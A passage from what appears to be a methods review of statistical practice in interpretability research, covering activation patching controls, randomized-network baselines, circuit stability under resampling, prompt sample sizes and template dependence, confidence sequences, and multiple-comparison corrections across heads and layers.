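Their first objection is that the test also flags as illusory the third hidden value in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the signal. After removing this direction's disconnected part, patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. But this figure assumes that the shortened direction is not rescaled. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch gives 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true carrier does.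 The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling. A network with a single output is an extreme case, but the result supports using other evidence alongside the test.

The second objection concerns the 46.7%. Wu and colleagues interpret an interchange accuracy of about 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 small solves 91.6% of these prompts. They add that the fractional metric can be large even when a patch barely changes the output probabilities. For example, if a patch lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half, but the model still predicts the correct name.

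That example relies on a starting difference close to zero, which is also a weakness of normalized recovery. The average difference in the IOI experiment was about 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. Makelov and colleagues also argue that several components share the position signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the prediction. Low accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a partial contribution.

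Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found accuracies of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Despite the dispute, neither they nor Makelov and colleagues think the MLP direction is where the model represents the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and judging a direction by more than its final effect on the output.

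Researchers can also check whether later layers use the patched value correctly. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* does this with a model trained to track a state through a sequence of moves. The researchers edited 16 dimensions of the model's residual stream to change one hidden part of the current state. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits with the same number of dimensions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match.

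A function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases in the first version of the task, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in those 16 dimensions. Similar success rates therefore came from quite different changes inside the model.

### Randomized networks as the control

With a control direction, researchers change the intervention but keep the trained network. They can also replace the trained weights with random ones and apply the same method. If the method finds an equally good explanation in the randomized network, its success on the trained network is weak evidence that the explanation describes something the network learned.

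*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to probes. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of each layer of the language model BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with new random weights, and used the rank test to compare the results. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from those on the random copies. The trained model's advantage over the copies increased in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

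Random networks do well here because the words carry much of the information, and some of it survives random layers. In a second test, which used probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT remained significantly better than the random copies, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline. A third test used Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Its token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. When those vectors were kept and every later layer was randomized, the last layer still explained about 38%. By its final layers, the trained model did significantly better than the randomized version, which is evidence that training added spatial information.

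These experiments measure what a probe can decode from a network's activations, not the effect of changing them. The same control is harder to use for patching because a fully random network doesn't perform the task. Its clean and corrupted runs score nearly the same, so normalized recovery divides by a number close to zero. Vig and colleagues avoided this by measuring the change in a ratio of probabilities, which they could also compute for a randomly initialized GPT-2 small.

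Randomizing only one part of the network keeps the behaviour intact. Makelov and colleagues did this with the layer 8 MLP. They drew random weights that gave outputs of the same typical size, trained a direction in the random MLP's hidden values, and added the resulting change in output to the real MLP's output. This patch reduced the logit difference more than the original MLP direction had. The search can therefore succeed without using anything the MLP learned, as long as the MLP sits between the heads that send the position signal and those that read it. This is much stronger evidence against the MLP direction than a failed comparison with random directions would be, because the control direction was also found by training.

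Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then swap values and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) finds that sufficiently complex maps achieve near-perfect agreement in every model tested, including models that cannot do the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close, and agreement rose roughly in line with task performance. A flexible map can evidently supply structure that the network lacks, so a high score from such a map is weak evidence that the network carries out the algorithm unless the same search scores clearly lower on an untrained network.

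## Variation between prompts and the sample size it requires

The effects and controls described so far are averages over prompts, and their precision depends on how much an effect varies between prompts. This variation determines how many prompts a study needs and how much a second study on new prompts could differ from the first. Méloux and colleagues observe that circuit studies seldom report it.

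### How much effects vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection (edge) in GPT-2 small on each prompt, for IOI and the greater-than task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. If the effects were normally distributed, an edge with a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would have an effect between 0 and 0.20 on about 95% of prompts.

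Computing the exact effect of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small takes about 65,000 runs for a single prompt, at two runs per edge. Most searches for circuits therefore use a gradient approximation such as edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP measures how fast the score changes as an edge's activation starts to move, then multiplies that slope by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. This assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations, so the estimate is inaccurate when the change is nonlinear.

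With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Part of the increase in this ratio is due to EAP's means, which were generally smaller than the exact ones. EAP also has an approximation error that more prompts cannot remove, so averaging over a thousand prompts gives a precise average EAP score that may still differ from the average effect.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

When a circuit is selected by ranking edges on their average scores, small errors in those averages can change which edges are included. Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9, and a study measures both on 100 prompts. If the standard deviations are half the means and the errors are independent, the study has a 7% chance of ranking the edges in the wrong order. If the standard deviations equal the means, the chance is 23%. When the order is wrong, a cut-off between the two edges selects the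 weaker one.

Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences with the bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one. Each resample has as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. They repeated the whole search on 100 resamples for each model and task, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

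*J* = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them).

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edge in common score 0. The average over all models and tasks was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, this means that they share about 72% of their edges. The average combines very different results:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
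| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

These circuits are small, so a difference of a few edges changes the index a lot. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had about 20 edges, and two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges score 16/24, or 0.67. The perfect score for subject–verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. In the Llama models, the IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so the low overlap there is between circuits that had not captured the behaviour.

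In the study, circuits from freshly generated datasets overlapped more, at 0.790, than circuits from resamples did. This is puzzling because a fresh dataset should vary about as much as a resample of the same size. The two conditions probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. The error rates also suggest such a difference. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, circuits disagreed with the model on 15% of prompts with fresh datasets and 66% with resamples.

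Changing the method while keeping the data fixed had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. On the greater-than task, the circuit with the lowest overlap (0.086) came from a configuration that took the median score over prompts instead of the sum, and replaced activations with those of a corrupted prompt instead of a mean.

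The Jaccard index also drops when two circuits differ in size. The circuit that scored 0.086 has 10 edges and the central one has 28, so the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. The two circuits share three edges, and both disagree with the model on about 20% of prompts. For the base model on IOI, one configuration produced a circuit of 448 edges that scored only 0.016 against a central circuit of 7 edges, although the sizes and score imply that it contained all seven. Reporting the fraction of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one would distinguish a circuit that only adds edges from one that has different edges.

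### What unstable circuits do and do not prove

Low overlap between resamples shows that the list of edges from one dataset is not reliable for the population of prompts, but it does not show why. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that several circuits fit the behaviour equally well, however much data is used. Non-identifiability would produce instability, but so would too few prompts or a poor approximation. Repeating the search with many more prompts would help distinguish sampling error from non-identifiability, because only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

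Two circuits with different edges may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of random words, later sees the start of it again, and has to continue it. They extracted three circuits for each of five sets of words, which differed in how common the words were. Even for the same set of words, two circuits in the largest model had a Jaccard index of only 0.385. But edges that the search selected for just one set of words kept 81% to 97% of their accuracy benefit on the other sets. Only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges selected for every set of words.

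Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that do not overlap. They found two subnetworks of GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every IOI prompt while all other edges were set to zero. The two shared only 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two circuits can therefore both pass the usual tests with little overlap. This undermines the claim that either one is the sole mechanism, although an optimizer that chooses among 32,000 edges may also assemble a route that the intact model hardly uses.

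High overlap between resamples shows that a result is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the result is right, because a biased approximation will select the same wrong edges from every resample. Faithfulness tests and controls are still needed to show that the result is right.

Even the least stable results show signs of a stable core. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of those 464 edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and the most common one, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Readers would learn more from a report of how often each edge recurs than from a single circuit diagram.

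### How many prompts one effect needs

For the average effect of a single component, the standard deviation leads directly to a sample size. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, so for a half-width of *w*,

*n* = (1.96 × standard deviation / *w*)².

If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean effect, a 95% confidence interval that extends 10% of the mean on either side requires (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 96.04, which rounds up to 97 prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the same interval requires 385 prompts.

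| Standard deviation / mean | Within 20% of the mean | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| 1 | 97 | 385 | 1,537 |
| 2 | 385 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many prompts. The head in the opening example had a mean effect of 0.60 logits and a standard deviation of 0.80. With 100 prompts, the interval was 0.44 to 0.76, or 27% of the mean on either side. Narrowing that to 10% would take 683 prompts.

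The formula needs an estimate of the standard deviation, which a pilot run of a few dozen prompts can supply. It also relies on the average following a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when a few prompts have enormous effects. Hoeffding's inequality avoids both requirements for any score confined to the range from 0 to 1. For an error probability of δ,

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2*w*²).

With δ = 0.05 and a half-width of 0.05, this gives 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 prompts. The number is large because the guarantee allows for the worst case, in which every score is either 0 or 1. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the ordinary formula would give only 16 prompts, which is too few to rely on the normal approximation but suggests how conservative 738 is.

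If the goal is to detect an effect rather than measure it precisely, the sample size depends on power, the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.8 and *w* becomes the smallest effect worth detecting. With a standard deviation of 0.80 logits, detecting a mean effect of 0.20 logits takes 126 prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, does the equivalent calculation for differences in accuracy, and uses simulation when the same questions are hard for both models.

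### Prompts built from the same templates

All of these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent, meaning that once the overall average is known, the effect on one prompt doesn't help predict the effect on another. Dependence between prompts usually causes far larger errors than effects that don't follow a bell curve. Prompts made from one template share wording and grammar, so a component with an unusually large effect on one is likely to have a large effect on the rest.

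Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) show in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that the circuit a model uses can depend on the prompt's template. They traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt, using prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the indirect object or the subject came first, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia 160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording. These results describe which signals pass between components, not how large their effects are, but they make it hard to assume that prompts sharing a template are independent.

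The usual measure of dependence is the within-template correlation ρ, the share of the total variance in effects that lies between templates. With *m* prompts per template, the effective sample size is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Suppose a study has 500 prompts from 15 templates, about 33 from each, and ρ is 0.2. The denominator is 7.47, so the 500 prompts carry as much information as 67 independent ones. That is fewer than the 97 needed to estimate the mean to within 10% when the standard deviation is half the mean.

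| Prompts | Templates | Effective sample size with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 67 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 74 |
| 500 | 50 | 179 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |

Generating ten times as many prompts from the same 15 templates barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 15/0.2 = 75 independent prompts. Writing 35 more templates nearly triples it. The 0.2 is an illustrative value for the correlation between prompts from the same template, and researchers can estimate their own by comparing the variance between template averages with the variance within templates.

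Ignoring the templates can make noise look like a strong result. Suppose a head's average effect is +0.3 logits in each of eight templates and −0.2 in each of the other seven, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each template. The overall mean is 0.07. A test that treats the 500 prompts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0001, while a test on the 15 template averages gives 0.33. The second p-value is more appropriate because changing one template's average from +0.3 to −0.2 would halve the overall mean.

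The right calculation also depends on the claim. If a study's claim covers only its 15 templates, the study has examined all of them, so the differences between them are not sampling error, and prompts drawn independently from that set are a sound random sample. If the claim is about indirect object identification in general, the templates are themselves a small sample, and the effective sample size is 67. Even that is optimistic, because researchers write templates by hand rather than drawing them at random from the sentences people use.

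Evaluations of language models have the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, and *evalci* implements them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the true standard error is 1.7 to 2.5 times the published one. These sources include no comparable survey of patching studies, but patching studies use templates heavily, which gives little reason to expect their standard errors to be more accurate.

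### Bootstrapping whole templates

The bootstrap adapts easily to templates. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, and a patching study can do the same with templates:

1. Draw 15 templates at random from the original 15, with replacement.
2. Keep every prompt that belongs to each drawn template, twice if the template came up twice.
3. Recompute the final statistic from these prompts. For a ratio such as normalized recovery, recompute both the numerator and the denominator.
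4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling templates requires no new runs of the network, since each prompt's effect stays the same. For the head with a mean effect of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.80, 500 independent prompts would give an interval of 0.60 ± 0.07. If the same number of prompts came from 15 templates with a ρ of 0.2, resampling templates would give about 0.60 ± 0.19.

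With only 15 templates, the bootstrap interval tends to be slightly too narrow. A simple alternative is to average the effects within each template and compute an ordinary confidence interval from the 15 averages, using the small-sample multiplier (2.14 instead of 1.96). This gives 0.60 ± 0.21, and a small chart can show all 15 averages.

Effects can also be dependent because IOI prompts with different templates share names, or because one stored activation serves as the replacement in many runs. A study that draws 32 replacement activations and uses each on 100 prompts measures 3,200 effects from only 32 replacements. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, advise researchers to account for this sharing and to choose heads, prompts or templates as the unit of analysis, depending on the design.

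### Comparing two components on the same prompts

Many claims are comparisons, for example that one circuit recovers more of the behaviour than another. Testing both circuits on the same prompts and averaging the per-prompt differences usually gives a much narrower interval than comparing two separate averages, because variation that affects both circuits alike cancels out.

Suppose two circuits' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.80 across prompts and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. If each circuit is tested on a separate set of prompts, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.80 × √2, or 1.13. If they share prompts, it is 0.80 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.36. Sharing prompts therefore gives the same precision with a tenth as many prompts per circuit. If the scores were uncorrelated, sharing prompts would not improve precision.

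Overlapping confidence intervals are therefore poor evidence that two circuits perform equally well. In the example, 100 shared prompts would give each circuit an interval of ±0.16, but the interval for their difference would be ±0.07. If the circuits differed by 0.10, their separate intervals would mostly overlap, but the interval for the difference would exclude zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. When prompts share templates, a bootstrap that resamples whole templates and keeps both circuits' scores together accounts for both the shared templates and the pairing.

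### Significant effects that are too small to matter

Prompts are easy to generate from a template, so a patching study can use enough of them to make nearly any nonzero effect statistically significant. If a head adds 0.01 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the mean over 10,000 independent prompts is five standard errors above zero, even though the head changes the odds of the correct name by only 1%.

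Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for words of different frequencies. The Jaccard index was 0.013 to 0.032 higher, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in all five models. The gap is 8 to 55 more shared edges in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges, about as large as the variation between repeated searches. They conclude that word frequency detectably influences which edges the search selects, but that this is not reliable evidence of separate mechanisms.

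Researchers can state in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. If the whole confidence interval lies above that margin, the effect is large enough to matter. If the whole interval lies between the margin and its negative, the effect is negligible, which is a much stronger conclusion than a failure to reach significance. If the interval crosses the margin, the question remains open, and more prompts would help narrow the interval.

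Kadu and colleagues used margins to test whether a name mover head in IOI has the same effect when an S-inhibition head changes. They fixed the outputs of both heads, which takes four runs, and calculated how much the name mover's effect differed between the two states of the S-inhibition head. In an exploratory analysis of three prompts, the difference was typically 2.6% of the name mover's effect. (Because they fixed the name mover's output, the test leaves out the main way in which S-inhibition heads influence it, by redirecting its attention.)

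They then registered two margins and collected 24 new prompts, three from each of eight unused templates. The typical difference had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range over which the name mover moved the score. They reduced the data to one value per template, and all eight templates met both margins. The difference was still more than ten times the computation's rounding error in all 281 combinations of heads and prompts that passed their screening, so rounding does not explain it, small as it is.

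The 0.10-logit margin was more than ten times the exploratory result, so it was easy to meet, and the 1% margin is more informative. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. A planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' differences were too close to rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

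The margin should depend on the claim. An effect of 0.05 logits is negligible in explaining why GPT-2 small gives the correct name a logit 3.6 higher than the incorrect one. It might matter in a study of 100 heads that each have a small effect in the same direction.

### Checking results as they arrive

Running more prompts is good practice when a result is borderline, with a p-value of 0.03 for example, provided the researcher settles the new number in advance. If the researcher instead keeps adding prompts until the result becomes significant, the ordinary p-value and confidence interval are no longer valid.

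A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true mean at one chosen sample size. Checking at more sample sizes raises the chance that at least one interval misses. Suppose a head has no effect on average, and a researcher tests it after every 50 prompts up to 500. The chance that at least one of the ten tests is significant at the 5% level is about 19%. If the researcher kept adding prompts and testing without limit, that chance would approach 100%.

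Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true mean. Because the guarantee covers them all, a researcher can check the interval after every prompt and stop at any time.

The simplest version divides the 5% error among the sample sizes. The interval after *n* prompts gets an error probability of

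δ(*n*) = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²),

and these probabilities add up to 0.05 over all *n*. Each interval then follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Since δ(*n*) shrinks quickly, the intervals are wider than ordinary ones. A half-width of 0.05 takes 4,172 prompts, compared with 738 for a single check.

Betting sequences lessen this drawback. For each candidate value of the mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below the candidate. If the candidate is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore consists of the candidates for which the gambler has not reached 20 units.

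The gambler wins quickly when the scores are consistent. Suppose every prompt has a recovery of 0.97, the candidate is 0.90, and the gambler always makes the largest bet that Asiaee allows, which is half the current money for each unit of difference. Each prompt multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 1.035, so the money passes 20 after 88 prompts. This consistency doesn't tighten the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which is based on the worst case whatever the scores are.

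Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The score was clipped normalized recovery.

| Circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to certify at least 0.90, betting | The same, Hoeffding | Prompts to certify at least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | more than 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | more than 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
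| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

For the 13-head circuit, certifying a recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 prompts with the betting method and 1,875 with Hoeffding's. Certification takes more prompts when the threshold is closer to the true value, which is why the 7-head circuit, with a recovery of 0.959, needed 1,545 prompts to be certified at 0.95 or above. After 2,000 prompts, the half-widths of the intervals were about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 with Hoeffding.

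Asiaee also tested the guarantee in 500 simulated studies of the digit-recognition network, checking each study's interval after every ten samples and stopping the study as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the studies, and the Hoeffding intervals did so in all of them.

Confidence sequences also work for paired differences. Asiaee compared two compressed versions of the digit-recognition network, one that merged hidden units and one that removed them at random. The two versions' rates of disagreement with the original network differed by 0.033. The Hoeffding half-width was 0.067, too wide to show which version was better, but the betting half-width on the same data was 0.016, which was narrow enough.

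A researcher who sees a circuit failing may want to sample more cases like the failures. This would bias an ordinary average, so Asiaee weights each score by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution, divided by its probability under the researcher's sampling method. An intervention sampled at twice its stated probability counts half as much. The weighting corrects the bias, but in two tests with five repetitions each, neither of two samplers that targeted failures took less median effort than ordinary random sampling.

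These guarantees assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the stated population. If that population is a fixed set of templates, the guarantee from the 102 prompts covers recovery only on those templates. Choosing the best of several circuits after seeing the results requires a further correction.

Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate, but does not establish that the metric measures the right thing or that the circuit reflects the model's causal structure. However long it ran, a confidence sequence for faithfulness would still have converged on a high score for the IOI circuits that Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested, even though those circuits missed most of the model's errors.

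## Multiple comparisons across layers, heads and positions

In a 2009 brain-imaging study, a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs because the researchers had not corrected for the number of brain regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose using BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averages each layer's activations over the words. It then correlates each layer's principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, with whether the review was positive or negative. Some combinations of layer and component had p-values below 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.113 is enough to reach that threshold, and it explains 1.3% of the variance. According to the paper, such weak correlations would probably not survive a correction for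 the number of tests.

A few of these correlations may be real, unlike the salmon's responses, because random layers preserve some information about the words. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes only chance correlations, so a comparison with randomized networks is needed to show what training added.

### How many false positives to expect

Patching studies often present their results as a heat map, where each cell is a comparison for one head or one combination of layer and token position. If *m* components have no effect and a researcher tests each at a false positive rate of α, the expected number of false positives is *m* × α, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains in an appendix on multiple comparisons.

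At α = 0.05, this gives about seven false positives for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99.9%. A scan of the residual stream at 12 layers and 15 token positions has 180 cells and would produce about nine false positives, and a scan of the model's 32,491 edges would produce about 1,600.

Correlation between the tests does not change these averages, but it makes false positives cluster. Adjacent layers share most of their residual stream, so their effects tend to be high or low together. In a model with no real effects, many scans would have few or no false positives, and an occasional scan would have a band of them. Such a band is easy to mistake for a mechanism that spans several layers.

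### Four corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. For 144 heads, a p-value has to be below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, so an effect has to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With 144 tests, the first few thresholds are nearly equal, so Holm's method helps mainly when there are few tests or when many of them have real effects.

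The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest rank *k* at which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, then declares the results with the *k* smallest p-values significant.

Suppose the six smallest p-values in a scan of 144 heads are as follows, and all the others are above 0.05.

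| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00010 | 0.000347 | 0.000347 | 0.000347 |
| 2 | 0.00030 | 0.000347 | 0.000350 | 0.000694 |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.000347 | 0.000352 | 0.001042 |
| 4 | 0.00120 | 0.000347 | 0.000355 | 0.001389 |
| 5 | 0.00160 | 0.000347 | 0.000357 | 0.001736 |
| 6 | 0.00400 | 0.000347 | 0.000360 | 0.002083 |

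Bonferroni keeps two heads, Holm keeps three and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. The right choice depends on how the researcher will use the list. If the heads are candidates for further experiments, a few false positives do little harm, so controlling the false discovery rate with Benjamini–Hochberg is enough. A claim that one named head carries out a step needs the stricter guarantee of Bonferroni or Holm, because a 5% false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole and not to any particular head on it.

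A permutation test on the largest effect gives approximately the same guarantee as Bonferroni but takes account of correlation:

1. Measure the effect of every head on every prompt.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On tails, reverse the sign of all 144 effects on that prompt.
3. Divide each head's new mean by its new standard error, and record the largest absolute value among the 144.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. A head is significant if its original value exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

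The test assumes that a head with no average effect is as likely to raise the score on a prompt as to lower it by the same amount. The effects of all heads change sign together, so the sign-flipped data keep the correlations between heads. If prompts share templates, the researcher should toss one coin per template.

This test suits scans across layers particularly well. Suppose the effects of 12 layers have pairwise correlations of 0.9. The permutation threshold is then about 2.4 standard errors, compared with 2.9 for Bonferroni, which treats the layers as 12 separate chances of a false positive. If the correlation were perfect, the permutation threshold would fall to 1.96, the value for a single test.

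The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers tests that are independent or positively correlated in a particular sense. This condition is often plausible for neighbouring layers but less so for heads with opposing effects. Marín uses the method across the layers of each model to compare attention in runs with correct and incorrect answers, and finds a significant difference at 15 to 39 layers per model, in models with 16 to 40 layers. The difference is clearly widespread, but 39 significant layers are not 39 independent confirmations, because each layer's input comes mostly from earlier layers.

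### Why the largest effect shrinks on new prompts

Even with a perfect correction for multiple comparisons, a researcher who scans many heads and reports the largest effect will usually overstate its size, because the head with the largest measured effect tends to be one where sampling error inflated the measurement.

If all 144 heads have a true effect of zero and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate will on average be 2.6 standard errors above zero. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.80 logits across prompts, that is an apparent effect of 0.21 logits. A test that ignored the other 143 heads would give this effect a p-value of about 0.009.

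Selecting heads by statistical significance also inflates estimates of real effects, and a stricter threshold inflates them more. Suppose a head's true mean effect is 0.20 logits, with a standard error of 0.08. Without correction, the head is significant if its estimate exceeds 0.157, and the estimates that pass average 0.24. With Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, the estimate has to exceed 0.286, which happens in only 14% of studies. Those studies correctly detect an effect, but their estimates average 0.33, about 64% too high.

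Brain imaging had this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2009 work on studies that found spuriously large correlations between brain regions and behaviour because they used the same data to select the regions and to measure the correlations.

The simplest remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and measure it on another, as Huang did with five heads in GPT-2 small. The second measurement is free of selection bias, and because it tests one head chosen in advance, an ordinary p-value and confidence interval are valid. If the researcher measures the top five heads again, there are five comparisons instead of 144, and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01. If the claim extends beyond the original templates, the new prompts should use new ones, because a head that happened to do well on the original templates will do well on them again.

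Asiaee notes that ordinary confidence intervals are optimistic after a scan and suggests dividing the error probability among the *K* components scanned. All *K* intervals then contain their true values at once with 95% confidence, so the interval for the selected component is also valid. Asiaee recommends showing these corrected intervals next to the uncorrected estimates so readers can see how much the selection matters. Asiaee also suggests that researchers stop sampling components that clearly won't be selected and use the remaining runs on the others.

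### The two-standard-deviation rule

Zhang and Nanda flag heads using a threshold of two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, so that they do not have to judge heat maps by eye. This rule does not test whether an effect differs from zero, and it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

If the effects of 144 heads were pure normal noise, a rule that flags effects more than two standard deviations from the mean would still flag about 4.6% of them, or six or seven heads. Using more prompts would not lower this number, because the standard deviation across heads would shrink along with the noise.

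The rule can also miss real effects when one head dominates. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.8, five have an effect of 0.1 and the other 138 have none. The mean is 0.009 and the standard deviation is 0.069, so the threshold is about 0.15 and the rule misses all five heads with the smaller effect. Without the dominant head, the threshold would be 0.04 and the rule would detect them.

The rule would miss these five heads even if their effects were statistically well established. With a standard deviation of 0.80 across 2,000 independent prompts, each head's standard error would be 0.018, so an effect of 0.1 would be 5.6 standard errors from zero, far beyond the Bonferroni threshold. The rule could also never flag more than 36 of the 144 heads, even if 50 were important, because at most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations from their mean.

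Zhang and Nanda's detections were much better than noise. When they swapped a name in the prompt and measured the effect by logit difference, they flagged seven heads, about as many as the rule would flag by chance. But all seven belong to the 26-head IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and the probability of this for seven heads drawn at random is about three in a million. The comparison is not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues also identified their circuit by patching activations in the same model.

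The misses were more serious, because the rule found only one of the three name movers in that experiment. Zhang and Nanda describe their discovery as far from complete and conclude that finding the full circuit requires manual inspection and path patching, which replaces activations along particular routes through the network. Their results do not show how many of the missing heads had small effects and how many the threshold excluded despite larger effects. A table of effects and standard errors for all 144 heads would separate the two cases.

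### Two studies in which correction was tested

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to change how often a story's events alter the relationships between its characters. They trained a probe to predict such "social" events from the activations of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, then added the probe's direction to the activations or subtracted it while the model wrote. They used six steering strengths, with 100 stories per condition.

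At the third strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 5.85 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 10.95), and subtracting it lowered the share by 5.62 points (0.68 to 10.47). Both intervals exclude zero, but both p-values were 0.0549 after Holm correction. Holm's method doubles the smaller of two p-values, so it must have been about 0.027 before correction, just above the required 0.025. The two adjusted values are equal because the method does not allow the larger p-value to have the lower adjusted value.

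Benjamini–Hochberg would probably have kept both results, because with two tests it keeps both whenever the larger p-value is at or below 0.05. A conclusion that depends on which of two respectable corrections is used is borderline, and testing more stories would be better than arguing about the method.

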